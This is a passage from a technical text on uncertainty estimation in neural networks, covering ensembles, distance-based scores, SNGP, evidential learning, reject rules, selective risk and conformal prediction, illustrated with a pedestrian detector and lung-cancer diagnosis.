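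In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with a single, much wider network that performed equally well on ordinary data. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. Both models also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

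Abe and colleagues then compared performance on ordinary and shifted images across 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. A single network's performance on ordinary images largely predicted its performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend. Ensembles did better on shifted images because they were better in general. This result also held for ensembles that mixed networks of different designs.

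Their other finding concerns disagreement itself. For squared error, there is an exact relation:

error of the average prediction = average error of the members − variance of the members' predictions

If two networks assign the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. Their average prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower by 0.01, the variance of the two predictions. In general, averaging predictions reduces squared error by exactly their variance, which measures how much the networks disagree.

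If disagreement also measures ignorance, it should be higher on shifted data than on ordinary data even when the individual networks are equally confident on both. Abe and colleagues found almost no such difference. Disagreement rose on shifted images, but only about as much as expected from the networks' lower confidence. Exact Bayesian inference does produce the extra disagreement, so they conclude that ensemble members are not true samples from a posterior.

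This is strong evidence against treating disagreement as a separate warning signal under moderate shifts. It is weaker evidence about out-of-distribution inputs, such as a letter among digits or a boat trailer on the road, because all of the shifted datasets contained the same classes as the training data. Abe and colleagues also accept that training one large network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. By contrast, a team with a working detector can train four more copies without redesigning anything.

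In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the networks make. Suppose that in the training images, nearly everything standing at a bus stop is a pedestrian. Five detectors with different starting weights may all learn to associate bus shelters with pedestrians. If they do, all five will misclassify a rubbish bin beside a shelter as a pedestrian, with high average confidence and almost no disagreement. The text classifier that relied on the word "Posting" would probably have had the same problem if it had been an ensemble, because every member would have been trained on data containing that shortcut.

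Even a small overlap in errors can remove much of the benefit of voting. If five detectors are each wrong about 10% of boxes and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about only 0.9%. If each detector is still wrong about 10%, but 4% of all boxes contain a false cue that causes all five to err, the majority will be wrong about 4.2%. Adding more detectors of the same kind cannot bring this below 4%.

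Software engineers met this problem decades earlier in N-version programming, where several teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. If the programs fail independently, the chance that all N fail together is the individual failure rate to the power of N. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this assumption.

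Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all of the programs on the same million test cases and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

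Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed independently in 1% of the tests, which is worse than any of them did, the chance of eight failing at once in any of a million tests would have been only about one in 5,000. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and the students gave very similar answers about which parts were hardest.

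Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli raise a more general problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Life-critical software must fail so rarely that no practical experiment could establish that the failures are independent.

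The idea has become popular again because language models can write many versions of a program cheaply (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). Whether this helps depends on how much the models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions by counting how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

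| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, the predicted agreement was about 13 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user who consulted both would gain little over consulting one.

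Some of this agreement on wrong answers may have causes other than similarity between the models. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models will agree on them more often than chance would predict. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all give the true answer and all be marked wrong. These explanations don't make voting among models any safer, because a plausible wrong answer will still get most of the votes.

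The overlap also affects the common practice of using one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overestimates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one network, and five times as much storage. Monte Carlo dropout with five passes takes as much computation to run as the ensemble but stores only one network. The ensemble's members, like dropout passes, can run in parallel if the car has enough hardware.

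The extra computation is a bigger obstacle for large models. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that people now often download a large pretrained model and fine-tune it, and that training or running several such models can take a prohibitive amount of computation. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model also removes most of the difference in starting weights, which was the main source of disagreement between networks in Fort and colleagues' experiments. The ensembles that Heiss and colleagues used partly avoid this problem because they could include language models from five families.

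Some ensembles need fewer parameters because their members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same weight matrix in each layer, and each member rescales the layer's inputs and outputs with its own two short lists of numbers. As *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) explains, each member adds p + q parameters to a layer with p inputs and q outputs, instead of p × q. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each member adds 2,000 parameters instead of a million. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that the members made almost identical predictions on familiar, shifted and out-of-distribution data, while the members of a full ensemble disagreed substantially.

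Snapshot ensembles save several versions of one network during a single training run, and these versions tend to stay in the same low-loss region. Another option is to train one network to imitate the ensemble's average prediction. This network takes only as much compute to run as any single network of its size, but the separate predictions and their disagreement are lost.

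## Estimates from a single network in one pass

A car whose camera takes 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If its detector needs 10 milliseconds per pass, five passes in a row take too long, and running them in parallel requires more hardware. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives real-time decisions as the main reason to estimate uncertainty with one network in one pass.

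Averaging several networks also doesn't correct faults they all share. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every member of an ensemble is overconfident far from the training data, the ensemble will be too. Researchers have therefore tried to improve single networks, either by measuring how far an input lies from the training data or by training the network to output an amount of evidence along with its answer.

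### The Mahalanobis score

Distances between raw images are not very informative, because moving a pedestrian a few pixels sideways changes much of the image. Researchers usually compare features instead, which are the numbers that the network's second-last layer passes to its last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a distance score that works on any trained classifier:

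1. Run the training images through the network and record the features f(x) of each.
2. Average the features of each class c to get its mean μ_c.
3. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which describes how widely features scatter around their class mean in each direction.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

d²(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

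Suppose the car's detector has only two features and two equally common classes. The pedestrian mean is at (0, 0) and the cyclist mean is at (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance is then the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

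| | Box A, at (3, 0) | Box B, at (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance to the pedestrian mean | 3 | 2 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to pedestrians | 2.25 | 16 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance to cyclists | 12.25 | 41 |
| Softmax confidence in "pedestrian" | 99.3% | 99.9996% |

Box B is stranger than box A because its second feature has an unusual value, and that feature hardly varies within a class. If the features are Gaussian, about a third of real pedestrians lie further out than A, but only one in 3,000 lies further out than B. Yet softmax gives B the higher confidence. Under these assumptions, the confidence depends only on the difference between the squared distances to the two classes, which is 10 for A and 25 for B. B's second feature adds 16 to both squared distances, so it doesn't change the difference.

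Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested how well several scores separated its test images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC for ranking CIFAR-10 images above house numbers was 0.90 for softmax confidence and 0.94 for the Mahalanobis score. Combining distances from several layers and shifting each image slightly towards its nearest class before measuring raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.99. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, softmax confidence rejected 32% of the house numbers, the basic Mahalanobis score rejected 55%, and the improved version rejected 96%.

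### Feature collapse

A distance score can only work if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. A classifier needs only features that separate its classes and can discard everything else, so an unfamiliar input may end up with almost the same features as a familiar one. This is called feature collapse. For example, if the detector recognises pedestrians mainly by a narrow upright shape, it may give a rolled-up carpet leaning on a wall almost the same features as a pedestrian, and no distance computed from those features can tell the two apart.

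Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied feature collapse in models that place a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Such a model is confident near the training data and uncertain elsewhere, with distance measured in the feature space. One of these models classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its AUROC for distinguishing them from images of house numbers was 0.498, which is chance level. With a constraint against collapse, the AUROC was 0.959. A second model improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained models also used a different network design, which may account for some of the gain.

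The constraint limits how much the network may shrink or stretch the distance d between any two inputs:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here h(x) is the feature vector, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the image from causing large changes in the features.

This is fairly easy to impose on many modern networks because they consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g never stretches a distance by more than a factor α below 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. This guarantee loosens quickly as blocks are added. With α = 0.5, ten blocks can turn a distance of 1 into anything from 0.001 to 58. The guarantee also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true. Liu and colleagues accept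 that strict preservation is impossible and probably undesirable, and aim for an approximate version.

### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes two changes to an ordinary network. During training, it measures how much each hidden layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if the stretch exceeds a limit. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, in which the similarity of two inputs is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Far from all training examples, the class scores approach zero and their variance approaches its maximum. SNGP then uses this variance to shrink the scores further, with the same formula as the Laplace approximation, so the output approaches equal probabilities for all classes.

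Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities are the safest output for an input about which the model knows nothing, in the sense that they give the best worst-case Brier or log score. The ideal prediction over K classes is therefore a mixture:

p(y | x) = P(familiar) · p(y | x, familiar) + (1 − P(familiar)) / K

If a detector with three classes is 95% confident but the box has only a 40% chance of being familiar, the confidence should be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 33%, or 58%.

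The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs in three tests. In the third, a language model had to recognise requests outside a chatbot's 150 services.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.969 |
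| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.964 |

A single SNGP network performs about as well as an ensemble of ten networks. On the image tasks, however, SNGP does just as well without its limit on how much the network can stretch distances between inputs, so preserving distance can't explain the improvement there. Preserving distance seems to matter more on the chatbot task.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP's uncertainty can shrink even where there are no data. Its approximation has a fixed number of adjustable weights, and with enough data, all their values become certain. In a one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty was suitably high in a gap in the training data after 1,000 examples, but after a million it was as low inside the gap as outside. Their method, DUE, uses a different approximation that avoids this problem, and on CIFAR-10 it ran only 3% slower than an ordinary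 network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUE and two similar methods as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with little extra computation.

### Do tighter clusters help?

Centre loss is a training penalty that pulls the features of each example towards its class mean. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that removing centre loss from a detector of unfamiliar images raised its average AUROC over three test sets from 0.9366 to 0.9483, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the covariance matrix used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

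The detector computes that distance from an early layer, which responds to texture, and a late layer, which responds more to the type of object. A small second network combines the distance with two other measures. Using the late layer alone lowered the average from 0.9366 to 0.9270.

These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. The 0.9483 comes from a single training run, and five runs with centre loss ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448. Ray also trained the second network on house numbers and random noise as examples of unfamiliar images, and two of the three test sets were made up of other images of these kinds. The detector still did better than an ensemble of five networks on the third set, CIFAR-100 pictures of unrelated objects, scoring 0.908 to the ensemble's 0.878. Ray writes that house numbers became harder to detect when they were left out of the training, but their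 reported AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.922.

The plain Mahalanobis score averaged only 0.6790 in Ray's comparison, and 0.61 on house numbers, where Lee and colleagues had got 0.94. Ray's underlying network classified 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 93% for the network in the new detector, which may explain part of the gap. An engineer who adds a distance score to an existing network should therefore test it on that network rather than rely on published figures.

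### Evidence as a count

Evidential learning skips distances. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class k, which sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible predictive distributions. In the version that Ray tested,

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, vacuity = K / S

The parameters are αₖ, the predicted probability of class k is pₖ, and vacuity measures how little evidence there is in total. For the detector's three classes:

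| Evidence for pedestrian, cyclist, lamp post | Dirichlet parameters | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 |
| 99, 99, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.01 |
| 7, 0, 0 | 8, 1, 1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.30 |
| 79, 9, 9 | 80, 10, 10 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.03 |

The network learns to output whatever evidence minimises its loss. This evidence isn't a real count, because a typical image occurs only once in the training set. If it were, the apparent separation in one pass between a box about which the network has no information and one that is truly ambiguous would be correct. Someone who began with every predictive distribution equally likely, then saw seven boxes exactly like this one and found a pedestrian in each, would have the posterior in the third row.

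### What the evidence measures

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising a loss cannot train a network to measure its own epistemic uncertainty. For example, a learner might output a distribution over θ, a coin's unknown chance of heads. As with the members of an ensemble, the average squared error equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so any spread in the distribution adds to the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the distribution puts all its weight on a single value of θ, whether the learner has seen ten tosses or a million.

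To prevent this, evidential methods add a penalty for moving away from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, with a weight λ that the engineer chooses. Bengs and colleagues show that λ largely determines the uncertainty. In their simulation of ten tosses of a fair coin, the learned distribution had zero entropy at λ = 0.00001 and 9.96 bits at λ = 10, out of a maximum of 9.97. With moderate or large penalties, the entropy fell with more tosses, but after 100,000 it was still 1.6 bits at λ = 0.1 and 4.9 bits at λ = 10.

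Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, say that the proofs in the 2022 paper contain an error about the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point. (The squared-error argument above doesn't depend on it.) They reach a sharper version of the same conclusion. For several widely used methods, a flexible enough network with unlimited data converges to

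αₖ = 1 + pₖ / λ

where pₖ is the true probability of class k. For a box with true probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, λ = 0.1 gives parameters of 9, 2 and 2 and a vacuity of 0.23. With λ = 0.01 they are 81, 11 and 11, and the vacuity is 0.03. The total evidence is always 1/λ, so it carries no information about how many similar boxes the network has seen. On real data, the measured epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although noise in the data cannot depend on a training setting.

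The formula covers only familiar inputs. Evidence may still be lower on unfamiliar ones, and Shen and colleagues accept that evidential methods can be useful for detecting such inputs. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), another critical paper, notes that many authors consider evidential methods state of the art for this task. In Ray's comparison, however, the evidential network had an average AUROC of 0.858, against 0.867 for an ordinary network's softmax confidence.

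Defenders of evidential learning mostly accept the theoretical criticisms. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies evidential learning to clicks on search results, acknowledges that its optimisation does not converge on the right shape of distribution. It cites the reply that practitioners should treat the method as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of epistemic uncertainty. Its method also stops training early and rewards the model for spreading its probability over several explanations that fit about equally well.

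This defence is reasonable if a team only wants to rank inputs and check the most doubtful ones. It fails if the team uses the number to decide whether it has collected enough night images, because the number may hardly change however many it collects. To fix this, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This takes more computation in training but still needs only one pass in use.

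### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect wrong answers. Liu and colleagues mention a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for trucks but none for pickup trucks. An image of a pickup truck is out-of-distribution, yet "truck" is a good answer. On the usual benchmark, the detector must still flag the image to be scored as correct.

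The blurred box that holds a pedestrian half the time and a lamp post the other half is the opposite case. If the training set contains thousands of boxes like it, its features lie in the middle of the training data and every distance score will be low, but the detector will be wrong half the time whichever answer it gives. A car that relied on distance alone would slow down for the pickup truck but act on its answer about the blurred box. Shen and colleagues therefore test separately how well epistemic uncertainty identifies unfamiliar images and how well total uncertainty identifies wrong answers.

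## Rules for accepting, refusing or handing over

When a network identifies a pedestrian with 84% confidence, whether the car should act on that answer also depends on the consequences of a mistake and of handing the case over instead.

### Chow's rule

Chow gave the optimal rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, handing the case over costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability p of being correct, accepting it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). Accepting is cheaper than handing over when

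10(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 0.9

With an error cost of C and a handover cost of c, the confidence threshold for accepting is 1 − c/C. Accepting has an expected cost of 1.6 at 84% confidence, so the car should hand over, but only 0.2 at 98%, so it should accept. If the probabilities are right, this rule minimizes the expected cost because it picks the option with the lower expected cost for every input.

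When some mistakes are worse than others, the general rule is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). Suppose that treating a pedestrian as a lamp post has a loss of 100, treating a lamp post as a pedestrian has a loss of 2, and handing over has a loss of 1. If a detected object has a 95% chance of being a lamp post and a 5% chance of being a pedestrian, "lamp post" has an expected loss of 5 and "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 1.9. Both are greater than 1, so the car should hand over despite its 95% confidence.

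An error in the confidence changes the rule's decision only if it moves the confidence across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

### What overconfidence does to the rule

An overconfident model can make exactly this kind of error even if it ranks its answers well. Here are 1,000 invented boxes in three groups, with the same costs of 10 and 1:

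| Group | Boxes | Stated confidence | Share correct | Cost of accepting all | Cost of handing over all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 99.9% | 99% | 50 | 500 |
| B | 300 | 98% | 95% | 150 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 93% | 70% | 600 | 200 |

The groups with higher confidence are also more accurate. But every confidence is above 90%, so Chow's rule accepts all 1,000 boxes, at a total cost of 800. Handing over group C would reduce the cost to 400.

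An engineer can fix this by correcting the confidences first, so that 93% becomes 70%, or by leaving them alone and finding the threshold with the lowest penalty on labelled examples. Any threshold between 93% and 98% works here. Both methods need labelled examples from the conditions in which the car will drive.

A single threshold may not be enough if the model is overconfident about cyclists but not about pedestrians. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The engineer then has more thresholds to fit, and a rare class may have too few examples to fit its threshold well.

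### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule needs both costs in the same unit, and it is hard to say how many minutes of a pathologist's time are worth one wrong diagnosis. An alternative is to describe a system by two rates. Coverage is the share of cases in which it gives an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold in the example gives three combinations:

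| Groups accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |
| A and B | 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 80 | 8.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage at every threshold. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Like AUROC, the curve depends on how the answers are ranked by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves.

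An engineer can then set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. Setting a minimum coverage suits a clinic whose pathologists have time for only twenty extra cases a day. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, which is to accept a case when its expected error is below a threshold and, if necessary, choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

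A target for selective risk can let a system accept answers that are often wrong. If the maximum is 5%, the system can accept groups A and B and then 80 random boxes from group C, which gives 44 errors in 880 answers, or exactly 5%. The answers for those 80 boxes are wrong 30% of the time, and the system can accept them only because the error rate on the other answers is below the target. Chow's rule with costs of 10 and 1 would hand over all of group C.

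The selective risk measured on a finite sample may also be too low by chance. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm that picks a threshold with a guaranteed bound on selective risk. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), the algorithm ranks inputs by softmax confidence and uses a binomial confidence interval. With 20 errors in 800 accepted answers, the observed risk is 2.5%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.6%. That limit applies to a threshold chosen in advance, so an engineer who tries several thresholds on the same examples needs a wider margin.

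### Which score catches the most failures

Any score that ranks answers, such as disagreement between networks or distance from the training data, can be used to decide which ones to refuse. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared scores from several research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. They tested on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes (such as an unfamiliar breed of ape) and entirely new classes.

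Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. The table gives the AURC for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with plain softmax confidence and with the Mahalanobis distance.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
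| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| With new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| With new classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

None of the methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range of failures. The Mahalanobis distance helped mainly with new classes, which it was designed to detect. Softmax confidence, computed from one pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on everything else.

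AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which a method can change. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict failures, had a higher AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC was better (6.7% against 7.3%). Dropout is the better choice here for a user who wants few wrong answers to get through.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons had probably understated how good softmax confidence is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence extremely close to 100% rounds to exactly 100%, so many answers get the same score and can't be ranked against each other. This happened to 82% of one transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 using 64-bit numbers.

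Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. Take ten answers ranked by confidence, one of them wrong. Moving the wrong answer from second place to first raises the AURC by 0.1, but moving it from tenth to ninth raises it by only 0.011. Their replacement divides the number of wrong answers accepted by the number of all cases instead of accepted cases, so each place adds the same 0.01. When they tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five. Small differences in AURC are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

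In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) propose that distance scores are bad at finding wrong answers because most of the variation in a classifier's features separates the classes, and softmax confidence already reflects that variation. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It then measures the distance in the remaining directions to correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with softmax confidence.

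In 382 of 385 tests under distribution shift, the combination of CANARY and softmax confidence ranked answers at least as well as softmax confidence alone, by a measure based on AURC. The improvement was often small, for example 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of the same transformer. It was largest for weak networks and for natural shifts such as unusual photographs. CANARY is probably worth adding to a working classifier, although softmax confidence still accounts for most of the combination's ability to rank answers.

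Distribution shift can also make abstention useless. Lehmann and colleagues had their models refuse the 10% of satellite and aerial images with the lowest confidence. On clean images, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers. The gain fell to zero as image corruption increased, and for the most overconfident models, the remaining answers became less accurate than if no images had been refused. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) similarly found that, as corruption of CIFAR-10 images increased, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved.

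### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of accepting or refusing one. The set contains the true answer at a chosen average rate, such as 90%, however badly calibrated the network is. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and choose the share of misses to tolerate, α.
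2. For each example, compute a score s = 1 − (the probability the network gives to the true class). A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, output every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose nine calibration boxes have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, and α is 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, the eighth-smallest score is 0.60, and the set includes every class with a probability of at least 40%.

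| Pedestrian, cyclist, lamp post | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 84%, 11%, 4% | pedestrian |
| 48%, 45%, 7% | pedestrian, cyclist |
| 36%, 33%, 31% | empty |

A planner can act on a set with one class and treat any other set as an abstention. If α were 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the set would have to include every class. With a 95% guarantee, the set can exclude classes only if there are at least 19 calibration examples.

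The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. If there are no ties, the new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, ordered from smallest to largest. The set contains the true class exactly when the new score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score, meaning its rank is at most k. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. In the example it is 8/10, or 80%.

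Nothing in this argument requires a good network. With a poor one, the threshold becomes looser and the sets larger, so coverage stays at the target but the sets are less useful. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the truth, and not the share of cases answered.)

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new cases, so coverage with a particular calibration set can fall below the target. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 95%, coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across calibration sets.

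The guarantee also does not hold for each individual case. As with calibration, a good average can hide poor coverage in a subgroup. If a tenth of all boxes come from night driving, coverage could be 94% on daytime boxes and only 54% on night boxes, and the average would still be exactly 90%.

An engineer who knows about the problem can calibrate separately on night boxes, because the same proof works within any group chosen in advance. Guaranteeing coverage in every possible group is much harder. Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani studied this in 2021 for methods that predict a range of numbers and make no assumptions about the data. One can guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases by aiming for 99% overall, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. They proved that no such method can do substantially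 better than this crude solution, which may need very wide ranges.

The guarantee also fails when the data are no longer exchangeable. If night boxes rise from 10% to 50% of all boxes, average coverage falls from 90% to 74%. The calculation in the four steps cannot detect this drop, because the true classes of the new boxes are unknown.

### TRUECAM and lung cancer

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues combine several of these methods in TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two subtypes of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from microscope slides. The system cuts each slide image into tiles because the whole image is too large for a network to process. An SNGP network, the distance-based design described above, classifies the tiles and helps reject slides that don't belong. Another step discards tiles that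 look equally typical of both subtypes, which made up two-thirds of the main network's training tiles. Conformal prediction then produces a set of possible subtypes for each patient, and the system sends the patient to a pathologist if the set contains both.

The main network was trained on slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas, an American research collection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 100 other patients for calibration and 89 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 20 trained networks and 500 random splits each. At a target of 95%, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 of the 89 patients and reduced the number of wrong diagnoses from 14 to fewer than four. Handing over 15 patients at random would have left about 12 wrong diagnoses. Abstention accounts for only part of the improvement, because the 14 errors come from the original network and TRUECAM's network is more accurate even before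 it abstains.

The conformal target doesn't limit the error rate among patients who get a definite answer. If a system abstains on 40 of 100 patients and misdiagnoses five of the others, its coverage is 95% but its definite answers are wrong 8% of the time. With a target of 99%, SNGP with conformal prediction had an error rate of 1.9% among definite answers, but the reported counts imply that only about 37 of the 89 patients got a correct definite answer, so more than half would have gone to a pathologist.

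Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested TRUECAM on CPTAC, a second collection with different patients. The prediction sets again reached their target coverage, but the researchers had calibrated them on 100 patients from CPTAC itself. The result is evidence that a hospital can restore the guarantee with its own labelled cases, but it is not evidence that a guarantee from one hospital carries over to another.

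In the most informative test, half the slides were normal lung tissue, which has neither subtype. Without a step to detect these slides, coverage fell from the target of 95% to 47.7%. Coverage would be 47.5% if it stayed at 95% on the cancer slides and every normal slide counted as a miss. Conformal prediction still worked on the kind of slides it was calibrated for, but it could not detect slides of another kind.

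Detecting 98% of the normal slides raised coverage to 93.1% but wrongly excluded 13.1% of the cancer slides. TRUECAM can close the remaining gap by recalibrating on a mixture of both kinds of slide, which produces larger prediction sets and more abstentions. This works if the mixture resembles the one encountered in use, though according to the paper, unexpected kinds of slide could still cause problems.

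All of these results come from stored slides. Nobody tested how pathologists handle the patients TRUECAM sends them, which the paper lists as a limitation.

### When the fallback is unreliable too

So far, handing over has had a fixed cost of 1, as if whoever receives the case always gets it right. If that person is wrong with probability e, the cost of handing over becomes 1 + 10e, and accepting is cheaper when

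10(1 − p) < 1 + 10e, which means p > 0.9 − e

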